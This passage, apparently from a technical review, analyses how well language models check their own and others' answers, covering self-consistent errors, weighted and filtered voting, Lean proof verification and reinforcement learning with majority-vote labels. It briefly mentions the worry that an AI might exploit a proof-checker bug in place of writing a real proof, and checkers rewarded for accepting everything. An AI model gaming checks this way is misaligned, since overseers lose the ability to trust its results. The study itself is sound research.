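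High false acceptance rates also occur in text. In *How LLMs Detect and Correct Their Own Errors*, Kumaran, Patraucean and colleagues (2026) asked Google's Gemma 3 27B to answer 7,227 trivia questions and then judge each answer with a single letter. It accepted 98% of its right answers and 68% of its wrong ones. Here too, the model had no independent way to check its answers.

Kumaran and colleagues also planted wrong answers written by another model, GPT-4o, for 1,929 of the questions. They labeled each one "the candidate's answer" in the prompt.

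| Wrong answer | Accepted by Gemma |
|---|---|
| Its own | 59% |
| Plausible, from the same category as the right answer | 31% |
| On the right topic but clearly wrong | 11% |
| Unrelated to the question | 2% |

Gemma rejected 98% of unrelated answers, so it was not lenient toward every answer. It was more lenient when an answer was more plausible, and its own errors were the most plausible to it. The paper attributes this pattern in one place to a bias specific to self-generated answers and in another to plausibility.

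The comparison between 59% and 31% is also not entirely fair. Gemma's own wrong answers all come from questions it failed, while the planted ones come from the whole set, most of which it answered correctly. It could reject a planted answer simply because it knew the right one. A fairer test would plant answers only on questions the model had failed. The comparison in *Verification Mirage* has a similar problem, although its analysis includes a term for each pairing of checker and question, which should remove part of it. Some of the apparent own-error dependence may therefore arise because models are poor checkers on questions they can't answer.

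Gemma seems to form most of its verdict on an answer before it is asked to check it. Kumaran and colleagues trained a simple classifier on the model's internal activations at the line break just after the answer, before the model had read the instruction to check. Given one answer that the model later accepted and one that it later rejected, the classifier ranked the accepted one higher 98.6% of the time. The model had no room to reason in this experiment, so a check that works through a list of constraints may behave differently. Among wrong answers, the confidence that the model stated in words predicted whether it would later accept its answer, but the probability it had given to that answer did not, so the verdict doesn't merely repeat the original choice.

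### When the error is a common belief

A shared misreading should do the most harm when the model has learned something false. *When Should a Language Model Trust Itself?* (Phalod, 2026) compared two multiple-choice tests that differ in this respect. ARC-Challenge has difficult science questions, while TruthfulQA has questions to which many people give the same false answer. Five small models chose an answer and then gave the probability that it was correct. The table shows how often a randomly chosen right answer got a higher probability than a randomly chosen wrong one, so 50% is no better than guessing.

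| Model | ARC-Challenge | TruthfulQA |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 88.6% | 66.7% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 76.5% | 54.8% |
| Phi-2 | 75.9% | 60.8% |
| TinyLlama-1.1B | 52.5% | 36.3% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-8B | 46.3% | 49.4% |

Checks worked well on the science questions for three models, but much less well for the same models on TruthfulQA. TinyLlama's checks did worse than guessing on TruthfulQA, so it tended to be more confident in its wrong answers than in its right ones. A model that has absorbed a popular myth can use it both to answer and to check, so a shared misreading would produce this pattern. Phalod offers this only as an interpretation, since the two tests differ in other ways too. The last two models were also right on only about 28% of the science questions, so their results there may reflect a lack of knowledge more than a failure of checking.

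The check also wasn't always worth the extra model call. On TruthfulQA, Qwen2.5-7B's total probability for the words of its chosen answer separated right from wrong 74.2% of the time without one. That score sometimes selects a different answer from the one the model checked, so the two figures don't cover exactly the same answers.

### Strong models checking olympiad proofs

*Hard2Verify* (Pandit, Xu and colleagues, 2025) provides evidence on stronger models. It uses 200 solutions to recent olympiad-level problems, written by GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4. Human experts marked all 1,860 steps and found 780 wrong, including steps that depended on an earlier mistake. Various models then judged the same steps. The error rates below are calculated from the two summary scores reported for each model.

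| Checker | Wrong steps accepted | Correct steps rejected |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 21% | 6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 21% | 12% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 56% | 3% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 90% | 2% |

Leniency explains most of the difference between strong and weak checkers here. The weaker checkers seldom rejected a correct step, but they accepted most wrong ones. Pandit and colleagues observe that the checkers' ranking roughly follows how well they solve hard problems, and suggest that a checker may need some minimum ability to solve such problems. A model that can't follow an argument can't identify a specific error in it, and seems to accept it by default.

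The results for self-checking are more mixed than in the medical study. Gemini found a smaller share of its own errors than of the other two models' errors. It may have particular trouble spotting its own errors, or its errors may be hard for any model to spot, since GPT-5 also did worst on them. All three models, including Claude, were best at finding Claude's errors. Comparing how well a model finds its own errors with how well it finds others' can therefore be misleading, unless other checkers judge the same errors.

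The results on correct steps showed a clearer sign of a preference. Gemini accepted 92.9% of the correct steps in its own solutions but only 85.1% of those in GPT-5's. A model probably finds an argument easier to follow when it would have argued the same way. This preference does no harm when the step is correct, but familiarity could also make a gap harder to notice.

Pandit and colleagues also report that checking was easier than solving, because models usually judged a larger share of steps correctly than they had written correctly. This standard is easy to meet. A checker that accepts every step is right only about the correct steps, so its score equals the share of correct steps. Any checker that rejects more wrong steps than correct ones will score higher than that, even if it misses most of the errors.

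### What shared errors do to the vote

A filtered vote counts only the answers that pass the check. With many samples, it returns the answer whose frequency multiplied by its acceptance rate is highest. If errors in answering are independent of errors in checking, a common wrong answer is no more likely to pass than a rare one. But if the model misreads the question in the same way at both steps, the misreading makes the wrong answer both more common and more likely to pass.

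Take the extreme case, in which the check amounts to solving the question again and accepting the response if the two answers match. The chance of accepting answer $a$ is then the chance of producing it, $p_a$, and the product becomes

$$p_a \times p_a = p_a^2.$$

Suppose a model checks its own answers and accepts each one with the same probability that it generates it. Each answer's share of the accepted votes is then proportional to the square of its original share, so the check can't change which answer leads and can only increase the lead. For example, suppose the right answer appears in 30% of samples, one wrong answer in 45%, and 25 other wrong answers in 1% each. After filtering, the leading wrong answer's share rises from 45% to 69% without any new evidence, and anyone who treats agreement as confidence will trust that answer more.

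Jin and colleagues tried nearly the same check on medical images. It accepted 83% to 95% of wrong answers, depending on the dataset, while an ordinary check accepted 68% to 76%.

Most real checks probably fall between a second attempt and a real test. In the same example, suppose that a share $s$ of checks apply a test that accepts the right answer 90% of the time and wrong ones 30% of the time, while the rest only solve the question again. The right answer wins with enough samples if

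$$0.30\,[0.9s + 0.30(1-s)] > 0.45\,[0.3s + 0.45(1-s)],$$

which holds when $s$ is above about 45%. Nearly half of the checks have to do something other than repeat the solution before the filter can reverse the result.

### Errors that every sample repeats

The worst case for majority voting is a wrong answer that appears in every sample. Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Too Consistent to Detect*, call this a self-consistent error. They took a model's answer at temperature zero and 15 more samples at a temperature of 0.5, and counted an error as self-consistent if all 16 answers had the same meaning. An answer with a 95% chance of appearing in each sample would pass this test nearly half the time, so a model that makes a self-consistent error may still answer differently if sampled again.

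In tests of nine Qwen and Llama models with 1 to 72 billion parameters on trivia and science questions, larger models made far fewer errors that varied between samples. The number of self-consistent errors, where a model repeats the same wrong answer across samples, stayed about the same or rose slightly, so they made up a larger share of the remaining errors. All of these models date from 2024, but Althoubi's finding that reasoning concentrates errors on fewer answers suggests that newer models still have the problem.

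Tan and colleagues then tested error-detection methods on four models. The table gives each method's chance of ranking a right answer above a wrong one, averaged over the four models and both sets of questions.

| Signal | Errors that vary | Self-consistent errors |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement in meaning across samples | 88% | 46% |
| Probability of the answer's tokens | 75% | 56% |
| The model's own check | 79% | 66% |
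| Classifier trained on internal activations | 91% | 81% |

The result for agreement follows almost directly from the definition, because a self-consistent error already has perfect agreement and no right answer can have more. The model's own check lost much of its accuracy, as a shared misreading would predict, but it still did better than guessing. Its verdicts can therefore contain some information about whether a unanimous answer is right, which the vote can't provide.

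Common ways of combining checks with voting often accept a wrong answer when the responses agree on it. Filter-Vote returns a unanimous wrong answer even if the checker rejects every response. Stopping rules can end sampling after as few as four matching responses. The system that Agrawal and colleagues tested never checks a unanimous answer. SETS can do better, but only if the checker rejects the answer in enough branches and the corrections then agree on a different one.

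Other models often don't share these errors. Llama-3.1-70B consistently made the same error on only 9.6% of the questions on which Qwen2.5-14B made a self-consistent error. This overlap is low partly because the larger model gets more questions right, and it leaves out questions on which Llama gave the same wrong answer only some of the time. A checker can also accept an error that it would never make itself. GPT-5 accepted some of Gemini's faulty steps, and Gemma accepted 31% of the plausible wrong answers that GPT-4o wrote for it.

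## When a check should overrule the vote, and who should check

Suppose four responses split three to one, and the checker accepts the single response and rejects the other three. A filtered vote returns the single answer, however unreliable the checker is. But three matching responses are also evidence, so the right choice depends on how informative the checker's verdicts are compared with the votes. Agrawal and colleagues expressed this comparison as a formula and used it to predict which of two checkers would improve on a plain vote.

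### Weighing a verdict against the votes

Let $p(v)$ be the chance that an answer with $v$ votes is right. Its odds are the chance that it is right divided by the chance that it is wrong:

$$\rho(v) = \frac{p(v)}{1-p(v)}.$$

The likelihood ratio of an acceptance measures how much it reveals:

$$\Lambda = \frac{\text{share of right answers the checker accepts}}{\text{share of wrong answers the checker accepts}}.$$

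A checker that accepts 90% of right answers and 30% of wrong ones has a ratio of 3. A checker that accepts everything has a ratio of 1, and its verdicts reveal nothing. By Bayes' rule, an acceptance multiplies an answer's odds by $\Lambda$. If the checker accepts an answer with $v_c$ votes, the new odds exceed those of a leading answer with $v_m$ votes when

$$\Lambda > \frac{\rho(v_m)}{\rho(v_c)}.$$

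Agrawal and colleagues estimated these odds on part of GSM8K, with four responses to each question. Answers with one vote were right 9.7% of the time, answers with two votes 51.1%, and answers with three votes 77.8%. The odds are about 0.107, 1.04 and 3.50, so a check must have a ratio above about 32 to overturn a three-to-one split.

| Split of the four votes | Threshold from the odds | Threshold if only one answer can be right |
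|---|---|---|
| 3–1 | 32.4 | 8.0 |
| 2–1–1 | 9.7 | 5.3 |
| 2–2 | 1.0 | 1.0 |

The last column is an addition to their analysis. Their formula raises the odds of the accepted answer but leaves those of the leading answer unchanged. Two different answers can't both be right, however, so evidence for one lowers the chances of the other. Taking this into account, the accepted answer is more likely to be right than the leading one when

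$$\Lambda > \frac{p(v_m)}{p(v_c)},$$

which is $77.8/9.7 = 8.0$ for a three-to-one split. With a ratio of 10, for example, the single-vote answer has a 52% chance of being right and the leading answer 42%.

If the checker also rejects the leading answer, that adds evidence. The checker with rates of 90% and 30% is seven times as likely to reject a wrong answer as a right one. If the two verdicts are independent, their combined ratio is $3 \times 7 = 21$, which is enough to overturn three votes by the second threshold but not by the first.

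Five acceptances in a row from this checker would have a ratio of $3^5 = 243$ if they were independent, but only about 3 if a fifth of wrong answers always pass.

### One prompt, two checkers

The experiment used three small solvers: Qwen2.5-7B, Mistral-NeMo-12B and Gemma-3-4B. Only the last two also worked on MATH-500 and the maths questions of JEEBench. The procedure was the same for each question:

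1. The solver writes four responses. If they all agree, the system returns their answer without a check.
2. Otherwise, a single call shows the checker one solution for each distinct answer. The prompt hides the vote counts and warns that at most one answer can be right.
3. For each solution, the checker names the strategy, quotes the facts it relies on from the question, and marks whether the solution uses each one correctly. It then lists the conditions that the strategy requires, marks whether each one holds, and gives a verdict.
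4. If one answer passes every test, the system returns it. If several pass, the one with the most votes wins. If none passes, the majority answer stands.

In one condition, each solver checked its own responses, and in the other, the checker was gpt-oss-120b, an open reasoning model from OpenAI with 117 billion parameters. Both conditions used the same responses, prompt and decision rule. A further test gave gpt-oss-120b the same solutions but let it reason freely and then name the right answer, or none.

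| Method | GSM8K | MATH-500 | JEEBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| One response | 85.1% | 51.6% | 20.5% |
| Plain vote over four | 88.5% | 56.4% | 24.0% |
| Structured check by the solver | 85.1% | 54.1% | 21.8% |
| Structured check by gpt-oss-120b | 93.5% | 62.3% | 27.5% |
| Free-form check by gpt-oss-120b | 94.1% | 66.0% | 36.7% |
| Oracle accuracy of the four | 94.5% | 68.8% | 41.8% |

The solvers' own checks did worse than the vote, while the same check by gpt-oss-120b gained 3.5 to 5.9 points. On GSM8K, the solvers corrected 18 wrong majority answers but made 57 correct ones wrong. The stronger checker, gpt-oss-120b, corrected 61 and made 2 wrong.

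The measured likelihood ratios explain why the results went in opposite directions:

| Benchmark and checker | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K, solver | 57.0% | 36.5% | 1.6 |
| GSM8K, gpt-oss-120b | 86.7% | 1.8% | 47.5 |
| MATH-500, solver | 56.3% | 43.3% | 1.3 |
| MATH-500, gpt-oss-120b | 60.8% | 5.2% | 11.8 |
| JEEBench, solver | 44.6% | 42.5% | 1.1 |
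| JEEBench, gpt-oss-120b | 25.0% | 0.5% | 48.9 |

By either threshold, the solvers' ratios are too low for their checks to do more than break a tie. Counting a rejection of the leading answer as independent evidence raises the GSM8K ratio only to 2.3.

One transcript shows that a self-check can fail even when the solver quotes the right sentence. In an altered GSM8K problem, Sara gets nothing for mowing a lawn the first four times and four dollars for each time after that. The solver copied this condition word for word but misread it, and approved a solution that paid her four dollars for every mowing.

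The stronger checker's results also give some support to the lower threshold. Agrawal and colleagues re-estimated the odds threshold for three-to-one splits at 51.9 on GSM8K and 27.9 on MATH-500, and the checker's acceptances alone fell short of both. Yet when it overturned 19 such splits, it corrected 15 answers and changed only two from right to wrong. The checker had also found fault with the leading answer in these cases, so its full evidence was stronger than the acceptance alone.

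A high likelihood ratio doesn't guarantee a large gain. On JEEBench, gpt-oss-120b almost never accepted a wrong answer under the structured format, but it accepted only a quarter of the right ones, so the majority answer was usually kept. Letting the model reason freely raised the gain from 3.5 points to 12.7. The structured format's only advantage was that its labels helped explain some of the errors on GSM8K, although it was meant to force careful checking.

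No checker in this system could help when all four responses agreed, because there was no other answer to choose. This mattered little on GSM8K and MATH-500, where unanimous answers were right at least 96% of the time. On JEEBench, however, 46.2% of unanimous answers were wrong. Checking those answers would help only if the system could decline to answer or start a correction.

### What the experiment leaves open

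The stronger checker had helped validate the altered half of the problems, which biased that half in its favour. On the original problems alone, its structured check still gained 3.8 points on GSM8K, 6.7 on MATH-500 and 2.8 on JEEBench.

The free-form check increased token use by 21% to 69%, enough to generate one to three more responses for a plain vote. Agrawal and colleagues did not test a plain vote with those extra responses, but it probably would not have matched the check's gains of 5.6 to 12.7 points, because the fourth response had added at most 1.4 points on any benchmark. The checker's size doesn't change this comparison much, because gpt-oss-120b uses only about 5 billion of its parameters for each token.

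A more serious omission is that nobody tested gpt-oss-120b alone on the original questions. On JEEBench, its free-form check picked no answer for 68.4% of the disputed questions, and a right answer was among the options in only 6.1% of those cases. The model probably had to solve many of the problems to recognise so reliably that every option was wrong. If it could solve them, the simplest improvement would be to use it in place of the small solvers.

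The gain may also shrink with better solvers. Three models with 24 to 72 billion parameters reached 96.9% on GSM8K by voting, against an oracle accuracy of 99.0%, so a checker could add at most 2.1 points. The experiment used only math questions. The checker also differed from the solvers in size, model family and reasoning training, so the experiment can't separate the effect of its strength from that of its independence.

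### Strength, independence and the task

Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, tested independence more directly. They used 37 open models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters on nine benchmarks, and had models check their own answers, answers from the same model family and answers from other families. They measured the gain from checking as the share of accepted answers that were right minus the share of all answers that were right. The gain was smallest for self-checks, slightly larger within a family and largest across families.

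Base rates explain part of this pattern. If right answers are three times as likely as wrong ones to pass a check (a likelihood ratio of 3), the share of right answers rises from 50% before the check to 75% among those that pass, but only from 90% to 96%. A strong model therefore has little room to improve when it checks its own answers, and more when it checks other model families, because some of those answers come from weaker solvers.

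The false acceptance rates don't depend on base rates in this way, and they suggest that checkers are more likely to accept wrong answers that resemble their own. Better solvers were more likely to accept wrong answers from themselves or their own model family, but slightly less likely to accept them from other families. When the checker and solver were different models, the checker accepted more wrong answers if the two models' solutions were more alike. Differences in how subtle the errors were may explain some of this.

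Reasoning training similarly made two generations of Qwen models better at solving problems and at checking answers from other model families, but they gained less from checking their own answers. One reason may be that the models already check their work as they solve. Phrases such as "let me check" appeared in 96% of Qwen3's responses and 73% of those from the DeepSeek models, compared with 1–2% for Llama 3 and Qwen2.5.

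The benefit of checking also depends on the task. Lu and colleagues found larger gains on Sudoku, logic problems and school maths than on knowledge questions. Solving a Sudoku can take a long search, but checking a completed grid only requires looking for repeated digits. Matrix multiplication has no comparable shortcut, and gains there were smaller. But self-checks gained little on any of the tasks, so an easy check wasn't enough when a model checked its own answers.

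The results for SETS suggest that the task has a larger effect. The detection rates that Chen and colleagues reported for Gemini 1.5 Pro imply a likelihood ratio of about 16 on Trip Planning, 3 on LiveCodeBench, and 2.5 on both MATH-500 and AIME. The model was the same throughout, so its strength can't explain why it judged trip plans much better. Each trip planning problem comes with a list of cities, dates and flights that the model can check against the plan one by one.

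However, explicit constraints don't guarantee a useful check. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's ratio was only about 1.5 on logic puzzles, which state their conditions explicitly. SETS can also gain without a high ratio, as it did on LiveCodeBench, because its corrections can supply new answers, whereas the system of Agrawal and colleagues could only choose among existing ones.

Both explanations therefore have some support. In the SETS tests, Qwen2.5-1.5B gained on some tasks but lost on MATH-500, which suggests that the task matters. Gemini 1.5 Pro gained slightly on MATH-500, which suggests that the model matters too. A fair test would vary the task and the model separately while keeping the vote and the opportunity for correction the same.

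### Making the check observe something new

A check can also become more informative if the same model has to gather evidence it didn't use when answering. MirageCheck, the method that Jin and colleagues designed for medical images, does this for answers that an ordinary check has accepted:

1. The model answers the question again without seeing its first answer. The new answer serves as a rival.
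2. In the *contrast* step, the model sees both answers but not the image. It writes a neutral question about a visible feature that would tell them apart.
3. In the *measure* step, a new call sees the image and this question but neither answer, and records what the image shows.
4. In the *bind* step, another call sees the recorded observation and the two answers in random order. It picks the answer that the observation supports, without knowing which one came first. The acceptance stands only if it picks the original.

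For instance, if one answer were air around the lung and the other were fluid, the neutral question could be whether the area beside the lung looks dark or white on the X-ray. The rival answer serves only to identify what the model should look for, so it doesn't count as a second vote.

On average across six models and five datasets, MirageCheck reduced the false acceptance rate from 71.0% to 39.5%, but it also reduced the share of right answers that passed from about 81% to 62% (calculated from the reported scores). The likelihood ratio therefore rose only from about 1.1 to 1.6, roughly the level of the self-checks that did worse than voting on GSM8K.

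Results on one dataset, PMC-VQA, show what the extra steps contributed. Each method in the table starts with the answers the ordinary check accepted.

| Method | Wrong answers accepted | Right answers rejected | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary check | 72.5% | 14.8% | 1.2 |
| Reject as many answers as MirageCheck, at random | 66.3% | 23.1% | 1.2 |
| Accept only if a second solution agrees | 64.9% | 18.7% | 1.3 |
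| MirageCheck | 40.3% | 31.4% | 1.7 |

Rejecting answers at random made the checker stricter without making its verdicts more informative. MirageCheck did better than both random rejection and solving the question again, but it more than doubled the share of right answers rejected and took about nine model calls per answer.

A majority vote over nine ordinary checks is no substitute for MirageCheck. In a comparison on two datasets, the vote accepted 76% of wrong answers, while MirageCheck accepted 56%. But Jin and colleagues ran the ordinary checks at temperature zero, so the comparison is weak evidence about nine varied checks.

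In the five-round correction loop, MirageCheck prevented most of the damage from false acceptances but did little to improve accuracy. Average accuracy ended at 41.3%, almost exactly where it started, whereas it fell with ordinary checks. The share of initially wrong answers that the checker accepted at least once fell from 87.7% to 42.7%, although it rose for one model, MedGemma, on three of the five datasets.

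The method still relies on the model to read the image correctly. If the model mistakes a white area for a dark one every time, the measure step will repeat the mistake and the bind step will use it as evidence.

### Running code

A program can supply evidence that doesn't depend on the model's reading or arithmetic during the check. In the earlier problem about the smallest multiple of 30 with only the digits 0 and 2, Gemini 1.5 Pro first answered 202020. A short program could test 30, 60, 90 and so on until it found the first multiple with the right digits, which is the 74th, 2220. It would return 2220 every time, however convincing the reasoning in the model's response was.

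The weak point is the translation of the question into code. For the invalid trip plan, a program could compare every leg with a list of flights. If the model misread the question and listed every connection as running in both directions, the program would run correctly and still accept the flight from Santorini to Stockholm. Such errors may help explain why the terminal agents studied by Luo and colleagues passed many wrong solutions.

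Tests also cover only the cases that someone thought to include. A sorting program can pass a hundred tests and still fail on an empty list. A formal proof can cover every case. In an example from De Moura's talk *Lean* (2026), a general-purpose AI rewrote zlib, a widely used compression library, in the programming language Lean. The new version passed the test suite, and the AI then proved the code correct for every possible input.

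### Proof checkers

Lean is also a proof assistant, a system in which people or AI models write mathematical proofs that a computer can check. A small program called the kernel tests every step against fixed logical rules. Freer and Subramanian's lecture notes *Lean* (2026) explain that users have to trust the kernel but not the proofs it checks. The check is the same whether the proof came from the checker's own model, a stronger one or a person, so own-error dependence doesn't arise at this stage.

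The largest test so far came on November 20, 2026, when Levent Alpöge released an AI-written proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 about the distribution of prime numbers. The proof contains 17 million lines of Lean, far more than anyone could review by hand in a day. Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified it the next day. Mathlib is Lean's shared library of mathematics. The certification rests on four conditions, each of which rules out a different failure:

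| Condition | Failure it rules out | How the communities checked it |
|---|---|---|
| The formal statement is right | A proof of some other claim | Experts in Lean and number theory had vetted the version in Mathlib |
| The code compiles | Missing or broken parts | Dozens of people compiled it |
| The code proves that statement | A theorem that only resembles the hypothesis | Two independent tools compared the theorem with Mathlib's version |
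| The proof is valid | An error in the proof, or a faulty checker | Lean's kernel and several other checkers accepted it |

*Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Sutherland, 2026) also checks that the main theorems depend only on Lean's three standard axioms, which are assumptions Lean accepts without proof. Without this check, the code could introduce the hypothesis itself as an axiom and "prove" it in one line.

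Proof checkers can have bugs too. Breitner (2026), in *Riemann con leche*, describes a short spike in 2026 in bugs found in Lean's kernel and other checkers, as AI models became good at finding them. Some people worried that an AI might exploit a bug instead of writing a real proof, though Breitner had not seen an agent try this without being told to.

Running several separately written checkers reduces the risk, because the same bug is unlikely to appear in all of them. This makes the checks independent in a way that repeated calls to one language model are not. Breitner went further and wrote con-leche, a checker formally proven never to accept an invalid proof. It was among the checkers that accepted the proof of the Riemann hypothesis.

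None of these programs can tell whether a formal statement means what its readers think it means. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a blog post published a week before the Riemann proof, warns that AI-written Lean code needs extra tests for this reason. In a passage quoted by theHigherGeometer (2026), the post examines 290 theorems that OpenAI had released with Lean code. For around 38 of them, the code did not state the main theorem of the paper, and OpenAI had never claimed it did. One paper claims to prove Lech's multiplicity conjecture, a problem in algebra open since 1960, but the main theorem in its Lean code is only a corollary from the paper.

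*Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (2025) had reported a formal statement of the Riemann hypothesis before the proof, so nobody could adjust the claim to fit what the AI had proved. Most questions put to a language model have no existing formal statement, so the model has to write one.

Translation errors then limit how strong the evidence from a passed check can be. Suppose a model can formally prove 20% of its right answers, while 5% of its wrong answers pass because it mistranslated the question. The likelihood ratio of a pass is $20/5 = 4$, below either threshold for overturning a three-to-one vote, even though the kernel works correctly. Having another model write the formal statement before seeing any answer would probably reduce these errors, but a misreading that both models share would still get through.

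## Training on verdicts, with and without known answers

Developers can train a model to check better instead of looking for a stronger checker, usually with reinforcement learning. In this method, the model writes several responses and a program gives each one a numerical reward. Training then updates the model's weights to make responses with above-average rewards more likely and the others less likely.

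If the developer knows the right answers, training can reward verdicts that match them. Without known answers, the model's own majority answer or verdict has to serve as the label, so training rewards a mistake whenever that label is wrong.

### Rewarding accurate verdicts

ByteDance Seed's programming system, which ranks programs by their positive verdicts, uses a model that was trained to check programs before it was trained to write them. Zhang, Guo and colleagues collected about 160,000 candidate programs from earlier training runs and ran each one against tests. The model read a problem and a program, reasoned about possible failures and gave a verdict. It received a reward of 1 if the verdict agreed with the tests and 0 if not.

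During this training, the share of accepted programs that were correct (precision) rose from about 78% to 89%, while the share of correct programs that the model accepted (recall) stayed near 96%. Together with the final verdict accuracy of about 89%, these figures imply that the false acceptance rate fell from roughly 60% to 27%. The likelihood ratio of an acceptance therefore rose from about 1.6 to 3.6.

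Learning to check also made the model better at solving. It solved about 26% of problems with one program, up from 20% before the training. With 256 programs per problem, both versions solved 57% to 59%, so the training mostly made correct programs more frequent on problems the model could already solve. The advantage lasted through later training on writing programs. The model with the checking stage reached about 38% accuracy, while the model without it levelled off at about 33% using a similar number of tokens. The model with the checking stage also kept improving when the researchers raised the limit on response length. It had more training in total, but the model without the checking stage had stopped improving, so more of the same training would probably not have closed the gap.

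Zhang, Guo and colleagues then trained writing, checking and revising together. They rewarded each program that passed the tests and each verdict that agreed with the test results. They did not reward a step for its effect on later steps, so a check that clearly explained a bug received no more reward than one that only reported a failure. The jointly trained model's first programs were correct less often than those of a model that had learned the skills separately (34% against 38%), but with the largest budget it scored slightly higher (61% against 60%).

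How rewards were compared made a larger difference. Suppose a third of programs pass and nine in ten verdicts are right. If the update compares all rewards with their common average of about 0.6, it reinforces most verdicts and discourages most programs because checking is easier. Comparing each reward with the average for the same step avoids this. The version with a common average reached only 51%. The researchers tested it only up to eight branches of eight rounds, but it also trailed at similar token counts.

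### What trained checks add to a vote

Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Incentivizing LLMs to Self-Verify Their Answers*, trained two small models to solve maths problems and check their own recent solutions. As the models improved, most solutions became correct, so a model could earn a high reward by accepting everything. The researchers therefore made the reward depend on how many solutions to the same problem were right. With $G_c$ right and $G_i$ wrong solutions among $G$, the rewards are

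$$\text{accept a right one: } \frac{2G_i}{G}, \qquad \text{reject a wrong one: } \frac{2G_c}{G}.$$

If six of eight solutions are right, the reward is 0.5 for accepting a right solution and 1.5 for rejecting a wrong one. A checker that always accepts then earns an average of 0.375 per solution, the same as one that always rejects, while a perfect checker earns 0.75. With a plain reward of 1 for every right verdict, the checker that always accepts would earn 0.75.

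After training, each response counts as $1+\alpha s$ votes, where $s$ is the probability the model gives to "Yes" when asked if the response is correct, and $\alpha$ sets how much the check matters. The table compares this weighted vote with a plain vote over 16 responses from the same trained model.

| Benchmark | Qwen2.5-Math-7B, plain | With checks | R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, plain | With checks |
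|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 86.0% | 87.2% | 91.0% | 93.6% |
| AIME 2024 | 23.7% | 26.7% | 52.0% | 57.7% |
| AIME 2025 | 21.7% | 19.0% | 36.7% | 37.7% |
| AMC 2023 | 71.3% | 73.3% | 87.5% | 92.0% |
| OlympiadBench | 39.1% | 39.7% | 47.6% | 51.0% |

The average gain was 0.8 points for the larger model and 3.4 for the smaller one. A check used 24% as many tokens as a solution for the larger model and 35% for the smaller one, so 16 checked responses used about as many tokens as 20 to 22 unchecked ones. Four to six extra votes would probably not have produced the smaller model's gains. However, the MATH-500 scores are the best of four values of $\alpha$ tried on that benchmark, and raising $\alpha$ from 0.1 to 1 removed the smaller model's gain there.

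The larger model's verdicts on its MATH-500 solutions were 87.2% accurate. Accepting every answer would have been nearly as accurate, because 83.6% of the model's single answers were right. If the checked solutions were those same answers, the reported scores imply that the model accepted about 60 of its 82 wrong ones.

In *S2R*, Ma, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained models to solve, check and try again within one response until they accept their answer. They first taught Qwen2.5-Math-7B this pattern with 3,111 examples, then compared two kinds of reward. An outcome reward gives +1 or −1 for the final answer only, while a process reward does so for every solution and every verdict.

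| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Examples only | Process reward | Outcome reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verdicts that were right | 61.6% | 74.6% | 66.5% |
| Wrong answers rejected | 66.8% | 64.8% | 70.1% |
| Wrong first answers corrected by the end | 6.5% | 12.2% | 13.6% |
| Right first answers spoiled by the end | 2.0% | 1.5% | 1.0% |
| MATH-500 accuracy | 81.6% | 83.4% | 84.4% |

The process reward improved the accuracy of verdicts more than the outcome reward did, but the model then rejected slightly fewer wrong answers, so the improvement probably came from accepting more right ones. The outcome reward helped the model catch and fix more errors.

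Ma, Wang and colleagues also found that models tend to check an answer by solving the problem again, even when told not to. They built their examples from checks that test the answer another way, such as by substitution. For Qwen2.5-Math-7B, these checks were less accurate overall than re-solving (62% against 77%) but rejected more wrong answers (68% against 57%). Their likelihood ratio was higher for two of the three models tested and slightly lower for the third.

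The base model scored 51.0% on MATH-500 before training and 84.4% after, but much of that gain has little to do with checking, since the standard instruction-tuned version of the same model scores 83.2%. These scores are for single responses, so they don't show whether the training improves on a plain majority vote.

*ReVISE* (Lee, Oh and colleagues, 2025) used preference learning, which trains a model on pairs of a better and a worse continuation. The better continuation is to stop after a correct solution and to write a marker that starts a revision after a wrong one. In the second stage of training, a correct solution follows the marker. The probability of stopping at the end of a response measures the model's confidence and serves as the weight of that response in the vote. With eight responses from a 1-billion-parameter Llama model on GSM8K, the weighted vote scored 33.9% and a plain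 vote over the same model's responses scored 33.2%. *ReVISE* had a larger lead over other training methods, but most of that lead came from better responses rather than the weights.

### Using the majority as the label

Zuo, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *TTRL*, introduced test-time reinforcement learning, which trains a model on the very questions it has to answer, without their answers:

1. Sample 64 responses to a question.
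2. Take the most frequent final answer as the label.
3. Give a response a reward of 1 if its answer matches the label and 0 if not.
4. Update the model using 32 of the responses.
5. Repeat with new responses from the updated model, which produce a new label.

The correct width in the rectangle problem is 5 metres. Suppose 26 of the 64 responses give 5 and the rest are split among other answers. The label is then correct, and the average reward is 0.41. Each response that gives 5 is 0.59 above the average and every other response is 0.41 below it, so the update makes 5 more likely.

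Now suppose the problem is to find the smallest multiple of 30 that uses only the digits 0 and 2. Of 64 responses, 29 give 202020, 19 give the correct answer, 2220, and 16 give other wrong answers. The label is now 202020. Responses that match it get a reward 0.55 above the average, while all the others, including the 19 correct ones, get a reward 0.45 below it. The update makes 202020 more likely and 2220 less likely.

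To see how this builds up, suppose that each update multiplies the odds of the rewarded answer by 1.5 and shrinks all the others in proportion:

| Updates | Rectangle: 5 (right) | Multiple of 30: 202020 (wrong) | Multiple of 30: 2220 (right) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 40% | 45% | 30% |
| 1 | 50% | 55% | 24% |
| 2 | 60% | 65% | 19% |
| 5 | 84% | 86% | 8% |
| 10 | 97% | 98% | 1% |

A plain vote returns 202020 both before and after training, but training makes the error harder to correct. Before any update, a filtered vote with enough samples would return 2220 if the checker accepted it more than 1.5 times as often as 202020. After five updates, the checker would have to accept it more than 11 times as often.

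As with any majority vote, taking more samples doesn't help when the most common answer is wrong. In *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) derive a bound for questions with two possible answers. It implies that if the model is right only 30% of the time, a majority-vote label from 65 responses is wrong more than 99% of the time.

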